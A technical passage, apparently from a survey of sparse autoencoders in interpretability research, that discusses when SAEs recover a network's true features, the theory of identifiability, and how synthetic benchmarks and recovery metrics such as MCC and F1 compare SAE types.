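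To correct this, researchers must train a series of SAEs to find the right L0, and then read more latents for every input, which gives up some of the brevity that made SAEs attractive. The method also relies on the untested assumption that the SAE has a latent for every feature. This was true in the artificial data, where the number of latents exactly matched the number of features, but a language model's SAE probably has too few latents to represent every feature present on an input. The average number of features present would then no longer be the right target for L0, and even the best L0 would not remove the hedging caused by having too few latents.

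## When theory says the true features can be recovered

An SAE's objective can favour a wrong dictionary, but under some conditions sparse data determine the right one. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it uniquely, up to reordering and scaling. If a network's activations met the conditions for identifiability, any SAE that fitted the activations well enough would recover the network's own features.

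*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) contains the strongest results of this kind. It proves that even a dictionary with too few directions can recover the most common features, given certain assumptions about the network and the training. The proofs are machine-checked, so any doubts should be about the assumptions.

### Why sparsity can make a dictionary unique

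Without sparsity, activations can be written as sums of directions in more than one way. If the activations fill a plane, any two non-parallel directions in that plane can describe all of them, and the data give no reason to prefer one pair.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and each text has exactly two features from a long list. The activations of French texts about cooking lie in one plane, which contains the French and cooking directions. The activations of French lists lie in another. Two planes in four dimensions usually meet at a single point, but these two share a line, the French direction. A researcher who found the planes could identify the feature directions from the lines where they meet.

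For this to work, the data must contain enough combinations of features, at varied strengths, to fill out each plane. Different combinations must also produce different activations. Peng and colleagues guarantee this with a condition called the lower restricted isometry property. For a dictionary $B$ with at most $k$ active features per input, there must be a fixed $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$\lVert Bv \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

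Suppose two different sets of strengths, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and $B$ would map it to zero, which the condition rules out.

The earlier two-neuron layer, with three directions at 120 degrees, meets the condition ($\gamma \approx 0.71$) if only one feature occurs at a time. It does not meet the condition if two can occur together, because the activations then fill the whole plane and any three directions that surround the origin describe them equally well.

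### How few rivals an exact dictionary has

Peng and colleagues assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. In this form, a fixed dictionary of $M$ directions meets the condition above, and every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of these directions, each scaled by a non-negative strength.

Earlier uniqueness results covered rival dictionaries with the same $M$ and $K$, but Peng and colleagues let both numbers vary. They assume that every set of $K$ features occurs on some inputs, at sufficiently varied strengths. Under this assumption, a rival that reproduces every activation exactly must allow at least $K$ active features per input. If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it needs at least $2K$ on some inputs. For example, if the network uses up to 20 features per text, a dictionary with one direction too few needs at least 40 on some texts.

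For almost every choice of true directions, the cost is much higher. In a layer with $d$ dimensions, a rival with $M'$ directions, where $M'$ is larger than $d$, needs at least

$$1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M}$$

active features on some inputs. With 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10% smaller than the true one needs at least 309.

Under the theorem, the sparsest exact dictionary is unique, but other exact dictionaries with the same number of directions can use only slightly more active features. For example, we could replace the cooking direction $a_2$ with one along $a_2 - \lambda a_1$, where $a_1$ is the French direction. The new dictionary can still represent cooking by adding some French back in, which takes at most one extra active feature. The assumption that every set of features occurs also excludes hierarchies, since a text about elephants is always about animals too.

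### Recovery with too few latents

A real SAE reconstructs activations only approximately and probably has fewer latents than the network has features. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, which they call the recovery principle. They consider dictionaries of $m$ directions, with at most $K$ active per input, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for that size. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ occurs, and let $p_{(j)}$ be the frequency of the $j$-th most common feature. The tail mass is the total frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common:

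$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

The dictionary recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. "Recovers" means that one latent has nearly the same direction as the feature and fires on nearly the same inputs.

The tail mass limits the error of a near-optimal dictionary. A dictionary that keeps the $m$ most common features and drops the rest has an average squared error of at most $K\,T(m)$, and a near-optimal dictionary's error is at most a constant factor larger than this bound. If it misrepresented a very common feature, the errors on inputs containing that feature would alone exceed the limit.

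Suppose that frequencies follow a power law, with $p_{(i)}$ proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha$ above 1 and a very long list of features, the tail mass is roughly proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$. The number of features that meet the condition therefore grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, which is slower than the width. With $C$ set to 1 for illustration:

| $\alpha$ | Features guaranteed at width 10,000 | Features guaranteed at width 1,000,000 | Increase in width needed to double the number |
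|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 100 | about 1,000 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | about 13 | about 63 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | about 1 | about 2 | 64 times |

The constant in the proof is huge, exceeding $10^{190}$ for $K = 8$ even if every other quantity takes its most favourable value. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in practice until the dictionary has room for nearly every feature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and SAEs in their simulations recovered far more features than it guarantees. The theorem is better evidence that SAEs recover common features first than of how many features a given SAE has found.

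The result seems to conflict with the previous section, where the composed dictionary had a lower loss than the true one. The difference is partly that Peng and colleagues' loss is the squared error alone. If the limit on active features equals the true number, replacing several active latents with one for a frequent combination does not lower this loss. Their assumptions also exclude the composed dictionary, because its directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are linearly dependent and so violate the lower restricted isometry property once two or more features can be active. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce this property.

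Recovery is also only approximate. The hedged latent tilted 17 degrees from its parent feature has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with that feature, so it would count as recovered at a threshold of 0.9.

### Parents and children

The recovery principle requires that when one feature is present, any other is absent with probability at least $\rho$. Activations alone are not enough to separate two features that always occur together, and the constant in the proof grows at least in proportion to $1/\rho$. A child feature, which never occurs without its parent, violates the requirement for any positive $\rho$.

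Peng and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for features in families of three, one parent and two children. They assume that the parent of an active family always occurs with exactly one child, and that neither child is too rare. A near-optimal dictionary then has separate latents for the parent and each child if the parent's frequency is at least a constant times the total frequency of the families beyond the $m/3$ most common.

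This theorem guarantees only that the latents fire on the right inputs. Let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be the strengths of a parent and a child, and $a_p$ and $a_c$ their directions. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

Both sides describe the same activation, with the same latents active on the same inputs, but the child latent's direction differs. An elephant latent could fire on exactly the right texts even though its decoder direction had a negative "animal" component. It would pass a test of when latents fire but could fail a test of their directions.

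Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$. With $\lambda = -1$ and both strengths equal to 1, the parent latent's activation falls to zero and the child latent adds both directions, as in Chanin and colleagues' solution. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent. If the parent has strength 0.2 and the child 0.9, even $\lambda = -0.5$ would require the parent latent to fire at −0.25. Activations can't be negative, so absorption causes reconstruction errors in such cases.

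That doesn't rule out absorption in real SAEs, because training may lower the sparsity penalty by allowing some reconstruction error. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, they still found partial absorption. Researchers don't know whether real child features are often stronger than their parents.

The theorem suggests why a general feature might disappear as an SAE widens and later return. Peng and colleagues consider features for pets, cats and dogs, with perpendicular directions and strength 1 whenever they are present. Every input is a pet, either a cat or a dog. A single latent would point mostly along the pet direction and fire on every input. With two latents, one would point along pet plus cat and the other along pet plus dog, so neither would fire on all pets. With three latents, each feature can have its own latent.

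In this simplified case the third latent is unnecessary, because two reconstruct every input perfectly, and it helps only if the strengths vary. For example, if pet has a strength of 0.2 and dog has a strength of 0.9, a latent along pet plus dog would return 0.55 for both. The proof therefore assumes that the strengths vary across their whole range, in every combination. Peng and colleagues found some cases of a returning parent in SAEs trained on text embeddings.

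### Too many features at once

The recovery principle also assumes that the SAE's limit on active latents matches the number of features the network uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments showed that latents mix features when this limit is wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

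Cui and colleagues analyse a simplified SAE that uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder, has no biases, and minimises the squared error without a sparsity penalty. They assume the features are independent. They show that if overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, a dictionary with exactly the true directions minimises the loss. That dictionary's latents can still fire at the wrong strengths.

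One of their examples uses three directions at 120 degrees, with feature strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The inner products with the three directions are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the latents return 0.3, 0 and 0. The second and third features are lost, and the first is recovered at less than half its strength. These errors disappear if features are so rare that they almost never occur together. Cui and colleagues prove that the best dictionary is then unique and correct, if there are as many latents as features.

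The reconstruction error understates the error in the feature strengths. In this example, the squared error of the feature strengths is 0.50, or 60% of their total squared size, while the squared error of the reconstructed activation is 0.03, or 25% of its squared length. Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight in the loss to the neurons that mix the most features.

But part of this failure comes from the layer rather than the SAE. The three directions cancel when added in equal amounts, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. No method could distinguish these two sets of strengths using only the activation. Peng and colleagues' postulate excludes such layers, so the two theories do not contradict each other. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, directions can overlap much less, so several features can be active with less interference.

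The SAE's error was still avoidable. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 reconstruct the activation perfectly with two features, but the encoder did not output them.

### What a one-step encoder misses

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as a form of amortised inference, because one learned encoder replaces a separate search for the best description of each activation. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss in quality, which is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal description for every activation.

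*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with a single linear step followed by a nonlinearity cannot always recover the true feature strengths, even in settings where a more thorough method could.

The difficulty appears when the two-neuron layer has five features, with directions 72 degrees apart. Only one occurs at a time, at any strength up to 1, so every activation lies on one of five rays, and anyone who knows the directions can identify the feature and its strength. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent, however, is active for all activations on one side of a straight line. To represent one feature, it must be inactive when either neighbouring feature occurs at full strength. The midpoint between those two activations lies on the feature's own ray, at strength 0.31, and it must be on the inactive side of the line if both neighbours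 are. The latent therefore misses its own feature at that strength, whatever its weights. A TopK encoder with one active latent solves this example, because it only has to find the largest of five inner products.

Peng and colleagues place no such limits on the encoder. They assume that the whole SAE's error is within a constant factor of the lowest error any sparse description could achieve. This assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the dictionary grows. If the dictionary has room for every feature and the postulate holds, the lowest possible error is zero, so only an SAE with zero error satisfies the assumption. Because training fits the decoder to the encoder's output, a poor encoder can also lead the decoder to learn the wrong directions.

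*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the one-step encoder with matching pursuit. The encoder selects the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. On artificial hierarchies, this method preserved the relations between directions within and across levels. Existing SAEs, even those with a loss designed for hierarchies, did not represent these relations faithfully. The reconstruction error also falls with each step, so a user can choose the number of active latents without retraining.

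Matching pursuit is greedy, so it can also miss the best description. Bricken and colleagues worried about powerful encoders because a better search may not give a better account of the network.

### Concepts with other shapes

In the five-feature example, the sparse linear model held exactly, and the only problem was the encoder's shape. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that each type of SAE builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the assumption is that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. For TopK SAEs, it is that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of latents.

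The first test of this used artificial data in two dimensions, where each concept was a cluster of points. A flat boundary could separate some clusters from the rest, but not those closer to the origin. Each latent was scored with F1, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of the concept's inputs on which it fires, so a perfect latent scores 1. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that scored 1 on a separable cluster, but none scored above 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate. TopK SAEs did only moderately well on both clusters.

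Another test used five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE that compares an activation with a set of learned points by distance instead of direction, and in which the number of active latents can vary between inputs. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. It also had the best-scoring latents for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for object classes in DINOv2, an image model.

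These results show that the choice of SAE affects which concepts a researcher finds, but they are weaker evidence that standard SAEs miss the network's own features. If a feature is a direction that combines with others, a cluster of activations need not be one. Tests based on clusters also favour a method that looks for clusters. The experiments used only concepts that exclude each other, but SAEs are meant to separate concepts that occur together. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised, and they do not present it as the best SAE for every purpose.

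### Features that form circles

Some concepts may need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found a circle for the days of the week, in addition to the circle of months described earlier.

Under Peng and colleagues' postulate, seven separate features for the days of the week could not all lie on a circle in a single plane. If two or more features can be active at once, the postulate requires any four feature directions to be linearly independent, and a plane contains at most two independent directions. To satisfy the postulate, the seven directions would also have to differ in other dimensions, and the circle would be only the most visible part of the arrangement.

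Peng and colleagues defend this explanation with an SAE of width 131,072, trained on text embeddings from Google's Gemini Embedding 2. They selected twelve latents related to months and ran the SAE on all 366 dates of a leap year. Using only the twelve activations, and not the decoder directions, they recovered the same kind of curve as in the original embeddings. Eight colour latents gave a similar result for 374 colours. A curve can therefore arise because neighbouring features are active on overlapping sets of inputs, even if their directions are all dissimilar.

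The demonstration shows that one-dimensional features are compatible with curves, but not that the network uses such features. Peng and colleagues chose the latents by inspection, and twelve suitably overlapping latents could trace a curve even if the network represented the date as a single quantity. Fel and colleagues' 2026 study of image models, which Peng and colleagues cite, starts from the possibility that a curve represents a single quantity, and uses blocks of directions to capture such curves and surfaces.

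### Are activations sparse sums at all?

The theorems assume that activations are exactly sparse sums of directions. Any part of an activation that doesn't fit this form would add to the reconstruction error and would presumably hinder recovery much as the omitted rare features do.

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) tested the assumption directly. It used an iterative search to find each feature's strength, so its results do not depend on a one-step encoder. Its main measure was the final loss (the squared error plus the L1 penalty), divided by the penalty weight $\lambda$ and by the average size of the largest strength. If the reconstruction is perfect and all active features are equally strong, this measure equals the number of active features. On artificial sparse data, the measure was close to the true number up to about 20 active features, then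 levelled off.

They applied the measure to the token embeddings of several small language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Every model's embeddings scored well below random Gaussian data, as the sparse linear model predicts. In four BERT models, all layers appeared sparse, especially the first and last.

This supports an approximate version of the assumption, but a Gaussian is a weak baseline. Tight clusters would also get a low score, even if they shared no features, because one direction per cluster would describe them well. The test may also become less reliable under heavy superposition. Deng and colleagues note that when features greatly outnumber dimensions, even data made of sparse sums start to look approximately Gaussian.

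## Measuring the gap on synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real network, so an SAE's dictionary can't be compared with it. Researchers can make this comparison on synthetic data, where they choose the features themselves. They pick a direction for each feature and decide how often and how strongly it occurs. For each input, they add up the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. They then train an SAE on these sums as if they were a network's activations, and compare its latents with the true directions.

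An early example is the 2022 report *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* from Conjecture, an AI safety company. It used data generated from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features present on a typical input. A plain SAE with an L1 penalty recovered the features well. Later datasets pack far more features into each dimension, and the results are much worse.

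### Distances between two dictionaries

Let $w_1, \dots, w_N$ be the true feature directions and $d_1, \dots, d_L$ the SAE's decoder directions, all of length one, so that an inner product is a cosine similarity. Conjecture's score finds the most similar latent for each true feature and averages the similarities:

$$S_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, w_i \cdot d_j$$

This ignores latents that match nothing. An SAE with every true direction and a thousand spurious ones would score 1. The average can also run over the latents:

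$$S_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \max_i\, w_i \cdot d_j$$

This version ignores features that have no latent, so an SAE whose latents were all copies of a single true direction would again score 1.

Recovery at a threshold $\tau$ is the share of true features whose nearest latent has a similarity of at least $\tau$:

$$R_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\big\{\, i : \max_j\, w_i \cdot d_j \ge \tau \,\big\}\Big|$$

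A recovery rate is easier to interpret than an average similarity, but it treats a similarity just below the threshold the same as a similarity of zero. Studies use thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, so their recovery rates are not directly comparable.

None of these three scores requires a one-to-one match. In the average over true features and the recovery rate, one latent can count as the match for several features, and in the average over latents, several latents can share one feature. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trace to a 2017 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka, pairs each latent with at most one feature. A standard algorithm finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, and the MCC is the average over the pairs:

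$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} \lvert w_i \cdot d_j\rvert$$

The sum has only as many terms as the smaller dictionary, so the MCC doesn't penalise a narrow SAE for the features it leaves unmatched. An SAE with 4,096 latents that exactly matched a quarter of 16,384 features would score 1. The name is also ambiguous, since *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses MCC to mean the correlation between true and estimated feature strengths.

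Uniqueness counts how many different features the latents point to. If $i^*(j)$ is the true feature most similar to latent $j$, then

$$U = \frac{\big|\{\,i^*(j) : j = 1,\dots,L\,\}\big|}{L}$$

It detects duplicates but ignores how close each match is.

None of these scores depends on when a latent fires. For that, researchers treat each latent as a detector for its matched feature. Its precision $P$ is the share of its firings on which the feature is present, and its recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires. F1 combines the two:

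$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These scores ignore how strongly a latent fires and the direction it adds. They also depend on how latents are matched to features. The usual method matches a latent by its direction, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) matches it to the feature whose occurrence correlates best with its activity. That paper uses MCC and F1 on synthetic data to check the tests researchers have to rely on when they don't know the true features, such as how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents.

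Even a random dictionary scores above zero on the direction measures. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.34 with any given vector. The scores are even harder to interpret if the true directions resemble each other. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) warns that one latent can then be similar to several features, and compares methods only within datasets of the same kind. In its more correlated dataset, every feature direction is a mixture of a random direction and a shared one, with weights of $\sqrt{0.3}$ and $\sqrt{0.7}$. If the random directions are perpendicular to the shared one, a single latent along the shared direction has a similarity of 0.84 with every feature, so every feature would pass a threshold of 0.8.

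### Scoring the composed dictionary

The three-feature example shows how much these measures can disagree. The true directions are $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and the composed dictionary is $\{e_1, e_2, (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}\}$. Suppose that feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone, and both together each occur on 20% of inputs, and that feature 3 occurs on 1%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the composed dictionary then has a lower training loss than the true one. Its scores are:

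| Measure | Composed dictionary |
|---|---|
| Nearest similarity, averaged over true features | 0.67 |
| Nearest similarity, averaged over latents | 0.90 |
| Recovery at a threshold of 0.8 | 0.67 |
| MCC | 0.67 |
| Uniqueness | 0.67 |
| Precision of firing | 1 |
| Recall of firing | 0.50 |
| F1 of firing | 0.67 |
| Explained variance | 0.98 |

The true dictionary would score 1 in every row, apart from a small loss of explained variance from shrinkage.

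Explained variance is high because feature 3 contributes only about 2% of the total variance. The average over latents is high because no latent points far from every true feature. Someone who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the dictionary was nearly right, although it is missing one of the three features. The average over true features and the MCC fall to 0.67 because they give the missing feature the same weight as the common ones.

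The firing scores show an error that none of the direction measures can detect. The latents for features 1 and 2 have exactly the right directions, but each fails to fire on half the occurrences of its feature, because the combined latent fires instead when both features occur.

Explained variance can rank two dictionaries in the wrong order. The dictionary $\{e_1, (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}, e_3\}$ has an MCC of 0.90 because it includes feature 3 and has a fairly close match for feature 2. But it reconstructs feature 2 badly when that feature occurs alone, and it explains only about 80% of the variance. Its recovery rate also depends heavily on the threshold, because the latent nearest to feature 2 has a similarity of 0.71. The dictionary recovers all three features at a threshold of 0.7 but only two at 0.8.

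Researchers can also use known features to test an objective without training an SAE. Sarawatula and Klindt mixed two sparse quantities into two-dimensional data and scored a dense grid of direction pairs for both sparsity and MCC. Because they trained nothing, a mismatch between the two scores could not come from failed optimisation. The sparsest pairs did not match the true dictionary. When Sarawatula and Klindt whitened the data, rescaling it so that its components were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the sparsest pairs were also the most accurate.

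Part of the mismatch comes from the sparsity measure, which depends on the average size of the outputs. That average is small for any direction in which the data vary little, whether or not the direction is a feature. The example also has only two features in two dimensions, so it has no superposition. Still, whitening had a similar effect on SAEs for two language models. With ReLU SAEs, the average explained variance fell from 0.81 to 0.77, while the accuracy of classifiers that used a single latent rose from 0.76 to 0.81.

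### Good reconstruction with few of the features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that trained SAEs can also have high explained variance and low recovery. They generated data from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. Features occurred independently, with strengths that varied around 1, and each input contained 20 of them on average. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its width and sparsity matched the data. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension, compared with about two in many earlier tests, because SAEs for language models typically have at least 32 latents per dimension.

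In the first dataset, every feature occurred on 0.625% of inputs. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features at a threshold of 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. These three types still explained about 67% of the variance.

The second dataset had a long tail of rare features, which is probably more realistic. Feature frequencies ranged from about three in a million inputs to 6% of inputs. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. SAEs with about the same explained variance can therefore differ roughly fivefold in how many features they recover.

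Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' recovery principle. Given the distribution of firing rates, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. A TopK SAE that missed the rest would describe typical inputs well but would be a poor tool for finding a rare capability. The other three types probably missed features that make up nearly half of all occurrences.

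Korznikov and colleagues scored only the directions, so TopK's 99.9% does not show that its latents fired on the right inputs. A rough calculation suggests that they often didn't. Random directions in 100 dimensions overlap slightly, so an input with 20 features also has nonzero inner products with the directions of absent features, typically nearly half the strength of a real feature. More than 50 of the 3,180 absent features would have an inner product above 1, compared with about ten of the 20 present. An encoder that used the true directions and kept the 20 largest values would mostly keep absent features.

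For this reason, *Beyond SAEs* treats the dictionary and the strengths as separate problems. Its synthetic data include 16 configurations, with up to 16 features per dimension. Keeping a dictionary fixed and replacing the encoder's output with a new search on each input brought the estimated strengths closer to the true ones. An SAE can therefore have a fairly good dictionary but still do poorly at identifying which features are present.

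### Why TopK recovered more

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead to its strict limit on active latents. TopK allows exactly 20 on every input, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU enforce their limit only on average, which leaves more room for other ways of representing the data.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The number of features varies between inputs in these data, and only about 9% of inputs contain exactly 20. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK can adapt to this variation, so in principle it should be able to describe the data better. Its failure to do so suggests that the difference depends on the solutions training reaches as well as on which dictionaries each type can represent.

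*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) supports this view. It trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 768-dimensional synthetic data with the same number of features, then changed the training recipe. The changes included a different sparsity target, a decreasing learning rate, and measures to reassign or reactivate latents that rarely fired. They raised the MCC from 0.53 to 0.81 for BatchTopK and from 0.48 to 0.86 for JumpReLU. The gains extended to rare features, although the paper's own method did better still. The comparison across feature frequencies comes from a single random seed. Much of the original failure could therefore be avoided without a new type of SAE.

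Shrinkage also helps explain TopK's lead over SAEs with an L1 penalty, because TopK avoids it. It cannot explain the lead over BatchTopK, which avoids shrinkage too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared TopK with an L1 SAE on a toy network that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. With about four active latents, TopK recovered all 22 features in each of three runs, at a threshold of 0.9. The L1 version recovered 77% on average. But TopK's recovery fell to 11% with 13 active latents, so a strict limit on active latents helps only if it is close to the right number.

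Korznikov and colleagues themselves doubt that TopK's lead extends to language models. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with partly random components scored nearly as well on standard tests as fully trained ones, and the same was true of the other SAE types. The researchers conclude that TopK's success is an artifact of the simplified data. This does not quite follow, because they also argue that the standard tests cannot be used to determine whether an SAE has found true features. If so, those tests cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

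The lead also persisted on synthetic data with correlated features. Korznikov and colleagues trained the same four types on SynthSAEBench, a larger benchmark, and measured the average nearest similarity between true and learned features:

| SAE type | Similarity at L0 of 20 | Similarity at L0 of 100 | Explained variance at L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
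| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

Here, explained variance and similarity rank the SAEs in almost the same order. Explained variance can still be useful for comparing SAEs on the same data, even though a value of 0.89 is weak evidence of recovery.

### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic data designed to have the properties that seem to cause trouble in language models. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Base firing rates range from 0.05% for the rarest feature to 40% for the most common, and an input contains 34 features on average.

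To generate an input, the benchmark draws a random number for each feature from a correlated normal distribution. A feature is a candidate if its number exceeds a threshold set by the feature's firing rate, so features with correlated numbers tend to occur together. The benchmark then arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 trees, in which each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child is removed if its parent is absent. If several children of the same parent remain, the benchmark keeps one at random, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Each child's strength scales with its parent's. The input is the sum of the remaining features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

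The directions are random and nearly perpendicular. On average, a feature has an absolute similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

They trained five types of SAE, but not plain TopK, with 4,096 latents each. They made the SAEs narrower than the true dictionary because they expect any SAE for a language model to be narrower than that model's true dictionary. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and repeated each run with five seeds.

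Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and the highest F1, about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly, in the middle. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, so no setting gave detectors that were both reliable and complete. These patterns match what researchers have reported for language models, where Matryoshka SAEs also do well on tests of their latents despite poor reconstruction.

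But the ranking conflicts with that of Korznikov and colleagues, whose Matryoshka SAEs came last on the same benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned their training to the benchmark. For example, they gave each group of latents in their Matryoshka SAEs a separate extra loss to revive latents that had stopped firing, which improved the results, especially at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment. Because the results for Matryoshka SAEs differ so much, neither ranking is good evidence about SAE types in general.

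To find out how well a detector could do, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised classifier on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.97. Each one applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activations, the same rule that determines whether a JumpReLU latent fires. The one-step encoder alone therefore cannot explain why the SAE scored only 0.88. At least for common features, an encoder of this form can detect them well, but SAE training does not find the right weights.

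Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the problem to SAE architectures and training, since the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in these data. This is a fair reply to people who blame all failures on nonlinear features, but part of the gap comes from the SAE's width. Minimising squared error favours hedging in any SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are features, whatever its architecture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't consider this a flaw in the test, because they want a method that returns clean features even when the SAE is too narrow. However, a perfect score may be incompatible with minimising squared error.

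Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the data one property at a time. With stronger correlations, explained variance rose for most SAE types while F1 fell slightly, as one would expect if latents mix features that occur together. When feature strengths varied more, the MCC rose because strong occurrences make a direction easier to learn, but F1 fell because weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. L1 SAEs, which did badly in most of the tests, had the best MCC under these conditions. They have no explanation for this result.

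### Matching pursuit can fit the interference

Matching pursuit, which selects directions one at a time, seemed a promising remedy for the limits of a one-step encoder. Theory gives good reason to trust such methods when the dictionary is known. *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (Khatib, Simon and Elad, 2020) describes a close relative, orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates the strengths of all selected directions after each step. If the data have a sufficiently sparse description in the given dictionary, this method recovers a solution close to that description.

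An SAE has to learn the dictionary at the same time, so the guarantee does not apply. On SynthSAEBench, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance than any other type but had poor MCC and F1 scores. A researcher who did not know the true features would have seen good reconstruction and no dead latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether superposition was responsible by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for every other type of SAE but rose for matching pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

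This could happen because each step of matching pursuit searches the whole dictionary for the direction that best fits the remainder. When there are many directions in few dimensions, it can keep lowering the error with directions that have nothing to do with the features present. For example, with 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best match for an arbitrary vector has a similarity of about 0.22, so subtracting it removes about 5% of the vector's squared length. In 1,536 dimensions, the best match removes less than 1%.

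This result supports Bricken and colleagues' worry about powerful encoders. It does not contradict the better results on artificial hierarchies in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, because the outcome may depend on how crowded the space is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested a version that always takes a fixed number of steps. A version that stopped when the remainder was small might fit less of the interference, but they note that early stopping has not improved results so far.

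### Near-perfect reconstruction with a dense code

A smaller study from September 2026, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), found a different failure. It examined when an SAE recovers features and when it merges them, an open problem from a research agenda on superposition. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to eight present per input. Some were child features that occurred only with their parents. Plascencia varied the number of these child features, the weight of the L1 penalty and the width of the SAE.

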